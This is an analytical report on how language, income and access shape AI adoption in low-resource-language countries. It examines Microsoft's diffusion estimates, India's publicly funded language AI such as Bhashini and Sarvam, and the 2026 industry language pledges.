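People might avoid AI because it answers poorly and costs more in their language, but many of them also lack electricity, a computer or an internet connection. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) compared AI use across 147 economies to separate the effect of language from these other factors. They found that 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. After adjusting for income, infrastructure and age, they estimated the effect of language at 2.1 percentage points.

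### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Nobody counts AI users in every country, so Microsoft estimates them from its own data. It calls the result AI user share, the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

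The first term comes from Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect usage data, including visits to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI sites. Microsoft leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of use a month. Where unusually few owners share their data, as in parts of Europe, it blends the country's figure with the global average.

For the second term, Microsoft estimates the number of computers per working-age person and rescales it. The country with the fewest per person gets 0.1, so that its estimate does not fall unrealistically low.

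The third term adds phones, which the Windows data do not cover. Suppose 30% of Windows users in a country use AI and the computer figure is 0.2. Then 6% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones generate 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes that 9% use AI on a phone. It subtracts about 0.5 percentage points for people who do both, leaving an AI user share of about 14.5%.

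More than half of that figure depends on the assumption that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their web use. The assumption matters most in countries where people go online mainly by phone, including many of the poorest.

Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimate. Microsoft groups the others into regions, so Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda share a single East African figure.

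### One language label per country

Misra and colleagues used FineWeb2, the web-text collection described earlier, to sort languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups. The high-resource group includes English, French, Mandarin and Japanese, and the mid-resource group includes Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Almost all other languages are low-resource. The researchers then used GPT-5 to identify each country's dominant language from the CIA's *World Factbook*, and assigned the country to that language's group. They compared low-resource countries with all the others.

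| Label | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-resource | Benin, Togo, Nigeria, Kenya, Haiti, Japan |
| Mid-resource | India, Nepal, Egypt, Thailand, South Korea |
| Low-resource | Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, South Africa, Pakistan, Indonesia |

A single language label describes Japan much better than it describes the countries of West Africa. Benin and Côte d'Ivoire both have French as their official language and many African languages, but the study puts them in opposite groups. The study labels Nigeria high-resource, presumably because of English, although tens of millions of Nigerians speak Hausa. Indonesia's label looks like a simple mistake, since the study itself lists Indonesian as mid-resource.

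Random errors of this kind usually make two groups look more alike, so the true effect of language could be larger than the estimate. But nobody has shown that these errors are random. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of labelling countries gave similar or larger effects, but they do not give the figures.

The shared regional estimates cause a similar problem. Six of the eight East African countries are labelled low-resource, while Sudan and South Sudan are not. Because all eight have the same estimated AI user share, comparing them would show no effect of language even if there were a large one.

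### What the adjustment does

The low-resource countries are poorer on average, so the raw gap of 11.4 points combines the effects of language and poverty. The study therefore gives more weight to comparison countries that resemble the low-resource ones in income per person, access to electricity and the internet, and age structure.

It first estimates the probability, p, that a country with those characteristics would have a low-resource language. The standard weight for a comparison country is then

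weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A comparison country with a probability of 60% gets a weight of 1.5, while one with 5% gets about 0.05. The first counts almost 30 times as much as the second, so a poor Spanish-speaking country can affect the result far more than Norway does. The main method then fits a model that predicts AI use from the language label and the same characteristics.

Misra and colleagues also tried three other methods. The last column divides each estimate by the raw gap.

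| Method | Effect of language (points) | 95% interval | Share of raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted model (main result) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 | 18% |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 | 20% |
| Weighting combined with a separate prediction model | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 | 15% |
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 | 16% |

Two of the four intervals include zero, one of them by only a hundredth of a point. The four estimates are similar, but they use the same countries and labels, so they are not independent confirmations.

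A few comparison countries carry most of the weight, so the comparison group is only about as informative as 21 equally weighted countries. Nigeria, Benin and Togo are probably among these few, since they resemble many low-resource countries in income and access to electricity. Their labels are also among the most doubtful, and moving a few such countries to the low-resource group could change the result noticeably.

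In the main estimate, language explains 18% of the raw gap in AI use, and income, infrastructure and age explain the other 9.3 points. Even at the top of the interval, language would explain only a third of the gap.

The study's headline figure of about 20% instead comes from dividing the 2.1 points by the low-resource countries' own level of use, about 10%. The effect is still large in absolute terms, since 2.1 points would mean 630,000 more AI users in a country with 30 million working-age people.

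The adjustment could make the estimated effect of language too large or too small. It does not include literacy or schooling, so if low-resource countries have lower literacy than others at the same income, the study wrongly attributes some of the effect of literacy to language. But people also have less reason to go online when little on the web is in their language, and adjusting for internet access removes this indirect effect of language.

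If Misra and colleagues' estimate is right, removing the language barrier would raise AI use in these countries from 10.0% to 12.1%, still far below the 21.3% elsewhere. That does not support their conclusion that building better training data is "the only solution".

### People who are already online

Microsoft's quarterly reports compare the Global North with the Global South, meaning roughly the richer industrial countries and the rest. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives these percentages:

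| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1 | 88.9 |
| Use the internet | 90.1 | 65.7 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1 | 48.2 |
| Use AI | 27.5 | 15.4 |

Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and newly connected people used AI as often as those already online, the share of its people who use AI would rise to about 21%, closing almost half the gap with the North. This estimate is probably too high, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and to have had less schooling.

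AI use is high among internet users in some countries labelled as low-resource for language. *Measuring AI Diffusion* estimates that 34% of internet users in Zambia and 33% in Pakistan use AI. In the 15 economies with the least internet access, the average was 23%, compared with 20% elsewhere.

This seems to contradict the idea that language holds back AI use, but people online in Zambia are more likely than others there to have learned English at school. The estimates may also be too high, because the minimum computer figure of 0.1 raises AI user share most where computers are scarcest.

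South Africa's AI use is also hard to explain by language alone. The study labels the country low-resource, but its AI user share reached 23.1% in early 2026, according to IT-Online, slightly above Japan's 22.5%. Many South Africans can use a chatbot in English.

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also cites weak management and institutions as barriers. It still recommends that developing countries adapt small, affordable AI systems to local languages, which could help people who are already online.

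### Whether the gap is widening

Microsoft published its latest edition on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports Microsoft's figures for April to June, which appear in the last row.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
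| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The difference in AI use between the North and the South grew by more than a quarter, while the ratio barely changed. Use grew at almost the same rate in both regions over the whole period, 26% in the North and 24% in the South, but the North gained more points because it started from a higher level.

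Microsoft wrote that AI adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in early 2026. This is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3) but not in relative terms, since adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the following quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, although rounding alone could account for the difference.

The difference in percentage points better indicates how many people are missing out, and the ratio shows whether use in the South is growing fast enough to catch up. If the South keeps adding about three points a year, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in the second half of 2028, more than three years after the North did.

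The language study's figures cover a shorter period and show a similar pattern. Between 2024 and 2025, AI user share rose from 8.5% to 9.9% in low-resource countries and from 17.2% to 21.3% elsewhere. The adjusted effect of language appeared to grow from 1.2 to 2.1 points, but a direct test found almost no change (0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00). Misra and colleagues therefore do not claim that the language gap is widening or narrowing.

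### Why OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures differ

OpenAI's figures look more encouraging. In September 2025, the company reported that by May of that year ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

AI use can grow faster in a poor country than in a rich one while the gap in percentage points widens. Suppose use rises from 2% to 6% in a poor country and from 20% to 30% in a rich one. The poor country's growth rate is four times as high (200% against 50%). The rich country's level of use falls from 10 times the poor country's to 5 times, but the gap between them grows from 18 percentage points to 24.

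This arithmetic explains only part of the disagreement, because Microsoft's ratio has hardly fallen. OpenAI's growth figure also covers an earlier period and a single product, so it includes people who switched from another chatbot. Phone use may matter more, because OpenAI can count people who use ChatGPT on a phone, while Microsoft infers phone use from activity on Windows computers. If AI use spread quickly among Nigerians who own only a phone, OpenAI's figures would rise but Microsoft's might not.

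Anthropic's Economic Index, also from September 2025, found a strong link between a country's income and its use of the chatbot Claude. Countries with 1% more income per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per working-age person. At that rate, a country with ten times another's income per person would have about five times its Claude use per working-age person.

Anthropic measures the amount of use rather than the number of users, so a programmer who uses Claude all day counts for more than someone who asks an occasional question. Programmers use Claude heavily and are more common in rich countries. This would make the gap between rich and poor countries look wider in Anthropic's data than in a count of people who use any chatbot.

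### Japan after the models improved

If people avoid AI because it works poorly in their language, use should rise after a sudden improvement in that language. This gives another way to look for an effect of language on use, and Microsoft points to Japan and South Korea as examples.

The table compares their AI user shares with those of France and the United States, whose main languages AI models already handled well. Most of the latest figures come from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Japan's 2025 figures are derived from the growth Microsoft reported.

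| Country | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | 57% |
| Japan | 16.8% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% | 47% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 25% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% | 21% |

Japan's growth over the whole period was about twice that of the United States or France. Its rise of 3.4 points in early 2026 is less remarkable than Microsoft suggests. Microsoft's own figure for the world is 1.5 points, so Japan's rise was just over twice the global average, although Microsoft calls it more than three times. France gained 3.8 points in the same quarter.

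The timing is also ambiguous. Accuracy on a general-knowledge exam in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, to about 80% with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, well before the surge. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored 87% on a harder version of the exam, slightly above its English score, and use rose faster afterwards. People may take months to notice that a chatbot has improved, so a delayed effect is plausible. But Microsoft also credits new national policies and a wider choice of AI products in Japan.

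AI use in South Korea has even more competing explanations. On the version of the Korean university entrance exam used to test language models, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), the government was promoting AI in schools and public services during the same year. In April 2025, a craze for using ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli also brought in millions of first-time users, and making these pictures takes little skill in any language.

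Microsoft extends the argument to the rest of Asia, which had 12 of the 15 economies where AI user share grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026. As evidence that models had improved, it cites a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. The exam covers the main language of only three of the 15 economies: South Korea, Japan and El Salvador. It does not test Thai, Mongolian or Khmer, although AI user share grew by 36% in Thailand, 32% in Mongolia and 25% in Cambodia. The share also grew by 25% in Russia, whose language has plenty of training data, though Microsoft warns that its data from Russia are limited.

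Even a clear effect in Japan might not carry over to a low-resource language. Japanese has far more text online than Hausa or Amharic, and almost everyone in Japan can read and get online. A better chatbot could therefore reach most of the population there, while many people in Niger or Ethiopia would still be unable to connect to it.

### DeepSeek in Africa

The spread of DeepSeek offers evidence about price and access. In January 2025 the Chinese company released a powerful open-weight model and a free chatbot. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions.

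Microsoft gives two main reasons for DeepSeek's success. The chatbot did not require a credit card or a paid upgrade, and Chinese companies such as Huawei promoted it through partnerships and telecom services. DeepSeek also did well where American services face restrictions, with a market share of 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba. It gained little ground in South Korea and Israel, where people already had products that met their needs.

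Nothing in this account suggests that DeepSeek was better than its rivals in African languages. Its popularity therefore fits the study's finding that income and access matter more than language. But ChatGPT already had a free basic version, so promotion and easier access may have mattered as much as price.

The figures do not show how many Africans started using AI because of DeepSeek and how many switched from another chatbot. *Measuring AI Diffusion* found that AI use worldwide rose sharply after the launch, which suggests that at least some users were new. The account of DeepSeek's rise in Africa comes from Microsoft, which sells a competing chatbot, Copilot.

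Microsoft's data may also miss some use of open-weight models. A developer in Nairobi can fine-tune DeepSeek on Swahili, run it on a local server and offer it through a messaging app. The people who use that service may never visit an AI website on a Windows computer, so Microsoft would not detect them directly.

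## India's publicly funded language AI

India has 22 officially listed languages and hundreds of others, and its government pays for language AI that companies have been slow to supply. This money supports a translation service called Bhashini, open collections of text and speech, and computing power that Indian companies and universities use to train their own models.

### Translation, data and processors

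The Indian government launched Bhashini in July 2022. It has its own app, but it is mostly used through other organisations' software. A ministry with an English website can send Bhashini a page and get it back in Odia, or send a recording and get a transcript. PIB, the government's press office, counts more than 350 AI models and 450 active customers on the platform. Bhashini handles text in 36 languages and speech in 22, according to Governance Now's *How India uses AI in the field of culture and languages*.

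Bhashini began with no digital data for some of these languages. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in December 2026 that people in the field described pictures aloud and translated their descriptions, according to Prokerala's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026). State governments now run their own collection campaigns, including one in Goa for Konkani.

AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, produces many of the open data sets. Its Sangraha collection holds about 118 billion tokens of web text in Indian languages and another 139 billion machine-translated from English, according to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026).

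The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, pays for computing. It has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, or about $1.1 billion at the late-2026 exchange rate. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, reports that the mission has brought together more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. Indian start-ups and researchers can rent one for about 65 rupees (69 cents) an hour. The processors belong to private cloud companies, which receive the subsidy.

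### A question at the Kumbh festival

According to PIB, a public-service chatbot for pilgrims at the 2025 Maha Kumbh, a vast Hindu festival in northern India, combined Meta's Llama language model with Bhashini's translation in 11 languages. IMPRI's *Digital India Bhashini (2022)* adds that apps and kiosks at the festival could recognise speech and read text aloud.

Suppose a pilgrim asks in Tamil how to get from the railway station to the river. A service built from these parts would work roughly as follows:

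1. Speech recognition turns the recording into Tamil text.
2. Translation software turns the text into a language that Llama handles well, such as English.
3. Llama writes an answer, using information about the festival.
4. Translation software turns the answer into Tamil.
5. Speech software reads it aloud.

An error in any of the first four steps can send the pilgrim to the wrong place. If each step were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, about 66% of answers would be right. This design made sense when Llama was much better in English than in Tamil. The best models now translate Tamil and Hindi almost as well as European languages. A new service could therefore drop the translation steps for India's larger languages, though smaller ones may need them for longer.

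Bhashini's usage is measured in inferences, or single runs of a model. Bhashini had passed 100 million inferences a month by the end of 2024, according to Harshit (2025). The total reached 3 billion by August 2025, according to the government's NeGD (2025), and has since passed 4 billion, which is only about three for each person in India. The pilgrim's one question would also count as four inferences, one for each step except Llama's.

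These figures show that other services use Bhashini, but not that people got the right answers. To find that out, someone would have to check a sample of conversations, or compare pilgrims who used the chatbot with others who asked a police officer. Such checks matter more as Bhashini spreads to hospitals, where a mistake could change a patient's treatment. At JIPMER, a public teaching hospital, doctors can dictate clinical histories and discharge instructions, according to Prokerala's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026).

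### What the processors produced

By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The 237 projects had approval for 9.3 million processor-hours, which 38,000 processors running around the clock would use up in about ten days. The total may leave out processors reserved for the 20 model builders, whose needs are much greater.

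The best-known results are Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, two models from the Bengaluru company Sarvam with about 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam reports in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained both from scratch in India on the Mission's processors, using 16 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger. Anyone may download them.

BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has built Param2, a smaller model with about 17 billion parameters. In November 2026 another company in the programme released Chariot-1, which includes a language model and a speech generator, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

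Many of the other projects are hard to judge. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) looked for test results from the first 12 organisations the Mission selected. Only Sarvam had published scores across several areas. BharatGen and the video company Avataar had published a few, and for the other nine the researchers found none in the areas they studied. Agarwal and Jain both work for India's national identity agency, so this criticism comes from inside the government. They note that some of the nine may have working models they haven't yet tested in public, and suggest that publicly funded programmes should take disclosure into account.

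The government may get some of its money back. It planned to take 1–2% of Sarvam in return for the subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15–30 million.

### Indian models against foreign ones

For its own test in Indian languages, Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages and wrote each in both the native script and Latin letters, making 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers and picked Sarvam 105B's about 90% of the time. This result depends heavily on which models Sarvam chose as opponents. The comparison also covered fluency, length and use of the right language and script, so an answer could win without being more accurate.

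Four studies by other researchers report less favourable results. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand implied meanings. In one question, a Hindi-speaking customer asks a shopkeeper for "the middle one", meaning the suit with the middle price rather than the second one mentioned. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,471 factual questions about India in English and Indian languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data* used translated graduate-level science questions, and *IndicDBBench* (2026) had models turn requests in five Indian languages into database queries.

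| Test | Sarvam model | Sarvam's score (%) | Foreign model | Its score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning, multiple choice | 105B | 77 | Gemma 4 31B | 86 |
| Facts about India, asked in Hindi | 30B | 39 | Gemma 4 31B | 67 |
| Graduate-level science | 105B | 72 | Gemma 4 31B | 84 |
| Database queries | 105B | 13 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 |

(The 39% is an average of Sarvam's published scores by subject, weighted by the number of questions.)

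Gemma is Google's free open-weight model, and Luna is one of OpenAI's cheaper ones, so neither is a frontier model. Sarvam did match Gemma on a translated maths contest, where both solved 94% of the problems when given four attempts at each.

The Sarvam models are designed to be cheap to run. The 105B model uses about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, while Gemma 4 31B uses all 31 billion. This does not fully explain the difference in scores, because a smaller Gemma model that uses about 4 billion parameters per token scored 80% on the science questions.

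Each test has weaknesses. Singh and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, which may have cut off models that write out their reasoning first. The science test may still contain bad translations. Across all the benchmarks the researchers translated, native speakers reviewed a fifth of the translations that had passed an automatic check and rejected 27% of those they reviewed. The team corrected the mistakes these reviewers found, but the reviewers did not see the rest. Bad translations add noise for every model, though, so they are unlikely to explain why Gemma wins in test after test.

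The database results suggest that language is not Sarvam's main problem. Sarvam 105B scored 20% even when the requests were in English, compared with 51% for Luna. In Indian languages, its score fell by about a third, while Luna's fell by about an eighth.

A direct comparison with the strongest models is harder. Agarwal and Jain found no Indian-language test that all the main Indian developers use, and the existing tests rarely include the best foreign models. On an English exam of very difficult questions, Sarvam 105B scored 11%, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5. The best foreign models would have to do much worse in Indian languages than in English for Sarvam to match them.

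Sarvam's stronger selling point is its price. On 22 November 2026 the company released an updated 105B model, which averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational tasks, compared with 74.0 for Google's cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Sarvam charges 25 rupees per million output tokens, which is about $0.26 at the November exchange rate, or just under a third of Google's $0.85. A post that Kanchwala quotes converts the 25 rupees to $0.15, which would be less than a fifth of Google's price. Sarvam's tokenizer also needs far fewer tokens than most foreign ones for languages such as Odia, which widens its price advantage for businesses that pay by the token.

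### Chips or data?

Sahdev argues that the Mission spends its money on the wrong thing. More than 40% of its budget goes to computing, which gets cheaper every year without government help, and the chips are outdated within a few years. Companies have much less reason to collect speech in a small Indian language, and a recording made today will still be useful in ten years.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data* gives some support for spending on data. The researchers continued training a small model from the American company Nvidia on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. When the Indian-language text came only from Sangraha's web data, the model's average score on Indian exam questions rose from 47% to 62%. Adding other public sources and machine-translated text raised it to 63%. They did not repeat the training without Indian-language text, so some of the gain may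 have come from the extra training itself.

After a point, adding more text helped less. In a second experiment, a model scored 59% when a tenth of its new training text was in Indian languages and 61% when three tenths was. These results cover languages that already have a fair amount of text, so they provide little evidence about Bodo or Santali, which do not yet have a billion tokens.

Speech data costs little compared with the Mission's budget. The Gates Foundation paid about $240 per hour of recordings for African Next Voices, not counting what others contributed. At that price, 200 hours in each of 100 Indian languages would cost $4.8 million, or about 1% of the Mission's computing budget.

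India needed to subsidise some computing if it wanted companies that could train large models. Sarvam might have rented processors abroad at a commercial price, but it would have had to raise the money before it had a product. The case for continuing the subsidy is weaker now that investors value the company at $1.5 billion.

### Foreign companies come to India

While India was building its own models, foreign companies competed for its users. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper subscription. Google had just offered 18 months of its paid Gemini plan to customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network, and Perplexity had made a similar deal with Airtel, Jio's rival. OpenAI chose New Delhi for an office, and Anthropic chose Bengaluru.

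In November 2025, OpenAI also published IndQA, a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and daily life. Experts in India wrote the questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. GPT-5 scored about 35%. OpenAI had selected questions that its best models usually got wrong, so the score shows room for improvement rather than how often GPT-5 fails Indian users.

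These offers are evidence against the idea that AI companies neglect developing countries as such. India has a lower income per head than Vietnam and a far lower one than Brazil, but it has more than 1.4 billion people. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that it has the second-largest number of AI users in the world. A company can justify losing money on free subscriptions for a year if it expects a small share of those users to pay later, or values having them as users for other reasons. It has less reason to do this in a country with far fewer potential users, such as Malawi.

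Attention is also uneven within India. IndQA includes Hindi, Tamil and Odia but not Santali, Bodo or Maithili. Similarly, Sarvam AI says its 105B model officially supports English and the ten most-spoken Indian languages. Google and OpenAI already serve most of those languages, so this part of India's public spending gave speakers of large languages another option rather than reaching people who had none. Bhashini does more for smaller languages because it has to cover all 22 official ones.

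### Can smaller countries copy India?

India's mission costs about 75 cents per person over five years. At that rate, Malawi would spend about $17 million. This is too little for a programme like India's, with its thousands of processors, but at African Next Voices' cost per hour, it would pay for about 70,000 hours of speech. That is nearly four times the roughly 18,000 hours the project had collected by 2026. A small country might therefore gain more by collecting data, as Bhashini does, than by building its own models, as Sarvam does.

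A small budget can limit the size of a model trained from scratch. South Africa's MzansiLM has 125 million parameters, less than 1/800 as many as Sarvam 105B. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) reports how accurately MzansiLM and other models labelled words by part of speech.

| Model | Parameters | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Setswana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MzansiLM, fine-tuned for each language | 0.125 billion | 30.5% | 37.8% | 5.6% |
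| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 68.6% | 71.6% | 52.2% |
| AfriBERTa | 0.126 billion | 86.1% | 86.9% | 82.5% |

MzansiLM did much worse than Meta's large general model at labelling words, but AfriBERTa, which is almost the same size as MzansiLM, beat both. The test is unfair to MzansiLM because it is built to continue text, while AfriBERTa reads a whole sentence at once and labels it. A country with little money can still build something useful if it chooses a narrow task and a suitable design. MzansiText, the open collection of text used to train MzansiLM, may prove more useful than the model itself because others can train on it.

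Regional projects have mostly adapted foreign models. AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, trained the first of its SEA-LION models from scratch but based later ones on open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. SEA-LION covers languages such as Burmese, Khmer and Lao, so Singapore's taxpayers help to fund AI for the languages of much poorer neighbours. Latam-GPT, led by Chile's national AI centre, builds on Meta's Llama. Its main purpose is to add knowledge of Latin America, since Spanish and Portuguese already have plenty of text online.

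Sarvam also adapted an existing model, building Sarvam-Translate on Google's Gemma 3. Sarvam-Translate can translate paragraphs in all 22 of India's official languages and longer documents in 15, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*. Adapting a model is much cheaper than training one from scratch, but it can make the model worse. AfroLlama, the adapted model described earlier, scored lower than the Llama model it was based on.

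### The argument over national models

Supporters of national models worry mainly about control, because a foreign company can raise its prices, withdraw a product or drop a language. In November 2026 Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that dependence on foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the government may ask sensitive industries such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models.

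That same week, Sarvam began selling access to models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies through a service called Token Factory. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes the anger this caused. The government replied that its support had gone to developing Indian models and that Sarvam had not misused it, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sarvam's other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, said that the service ran on processors the company had bought privately and that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country.

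Token Factory weakens the case for training a model from scratch, because it provides much of the control that supporters of such training want. The Chinese models run on computers in India, so the data stays there, and DeepSeek cannot switch off a copy that Sarvam has already downloaded. But DeepSeek could stop publishing new versions, and a ministry might worry about hidden flaws in a model whose training it did not oversee. These are good reasons to train a model from scratch for defence work, but they matter less for a chatbot that gives directions at a festival.

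Sarvam's engineers prepared the data, designed the training and built the software that runs the models, and they can use that experience on the next model or take it to other Indian companies. People who only download and adapt foreign models learn less about the early stages of training. The experience could remain useful for longer than any single model, though its value is hard to measure.

Critics argue that twenty teams building separate models will spend money repeating much of the same work, and that most will probably concentrate on the same widely spoken languages. They say a few shared models and one common set of tests would leave more money for languages that nobody covers. The counterargument is that nobody can tell in advance which team will succeed, so a government that backs only one may choose badly.

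A national model also has to keep improving. Sarvam released its 105B model in February 2026, and within months a free Google model was outscoring it on most Indian-language tests. Sarvam can afford regular updates because it has private investors and paying customers. A smaller country that trains one model with a single grant may find it out of date before its public services adopt it. A good collection of recordings, however, can be used to improve each new model.

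## The company pledges of 2026

India also used its position as host of an international AI summit to get companies to make promises about language. On 19 February 2026, in New Delhi, Indian and foreign developers signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Seven months later the Gates Foundation published a second voluntary pledge, with far more signatories and a five-year goal.

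### What the companies promised in New Delhi

The New Delhi commitments have two parts. In the first, companies promise to publish anonymous summaries of how people use their AI systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, which closely follows the Indian government's announcement, describes the second as a promise to work with governments and local organisations on data sets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultures.

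This is mainly a promise to test. A company could keep it by publishing results that show its model fails in Santali, even if it never fixes the model. Those results would still be useful, because few low-resource languages have good tests. For this reason, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, regard the promise as a big step forward, though they worry that companies will treat it as a formality.

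Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of them. Seven are foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam and Soket). In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), India's technology minister calls twelve leaders to the stage by their first names. The transcript renders BharatGen as "Bharat Jain" and Gnani as "Jani". If software made the transcript, as seems likely, these are the same kind of errors with names that researchers found in tests of African speech.

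Companies can choose their own tools and methods for the language tests, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. The Asia Group reports that they agreed to publish the usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but mentions no deadline for the tests. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* describes the process's reporting framework as a voluntary format for disclosing how a company governs AI and manages risks, so a company could presumably file a full report without giving its error rate in a language such as Hausa.

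### What has appeared since February

Signatories have since produced projects, reviews and guidance, which are less useful to a buyer than scores for each company's models in each language. Anthropic announced at the summit that it would develop local tests with three Indian partners: Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Microsoft's researchers reviewed existing multilingual benchmarks and found that many languages with millions of users appear in only one, according to Bhatia and colleagues.

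In July the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which gives guidance on testing for serious misuse in other languages. The guidance cites the New Delhi commitments and notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages.

Elizabeth Kelly, who runs Anthropic's work on socially useful applications, said in September that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular" (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). The admission is candid, but a clinic in Kano would also need to know how far Claude lags in Hausa and on which tasks.

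### A goal of 3.4 billion people

Kelly was speaking at the launch of the second pledge on 21 September. Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets out its goal, which is that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages will be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice". The signatories plan to work on four things:

1. data that any developer can use under an open licence
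2. tests that measure progress towards the goal
3. models and applications that smaller developers can also use
4. safe delivery, with protection for privacy, consent and communities' control over their data.

The Gates Foundation does not explain where it got the figure of 3.4 billion, which is about two fifths of the world's population. Other sources give very different figures. The Center for Global Development estimates that AI poorly represents the languages and local conditions of 4 billion people. Song and colleagues refer to a further 1.2 billion people whom AI's benefits could reach.

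Such an estimate depends heavily on whom it includes. A Kenyan who speaks Kikuyu at home and English at work could count as underserved or not. So could a Hindi speaker, since AI translates Hindi well but phone assistants often don't support it. Hindi has about 600 million speakers, so including or excluding them can change the total by more than a sixth.

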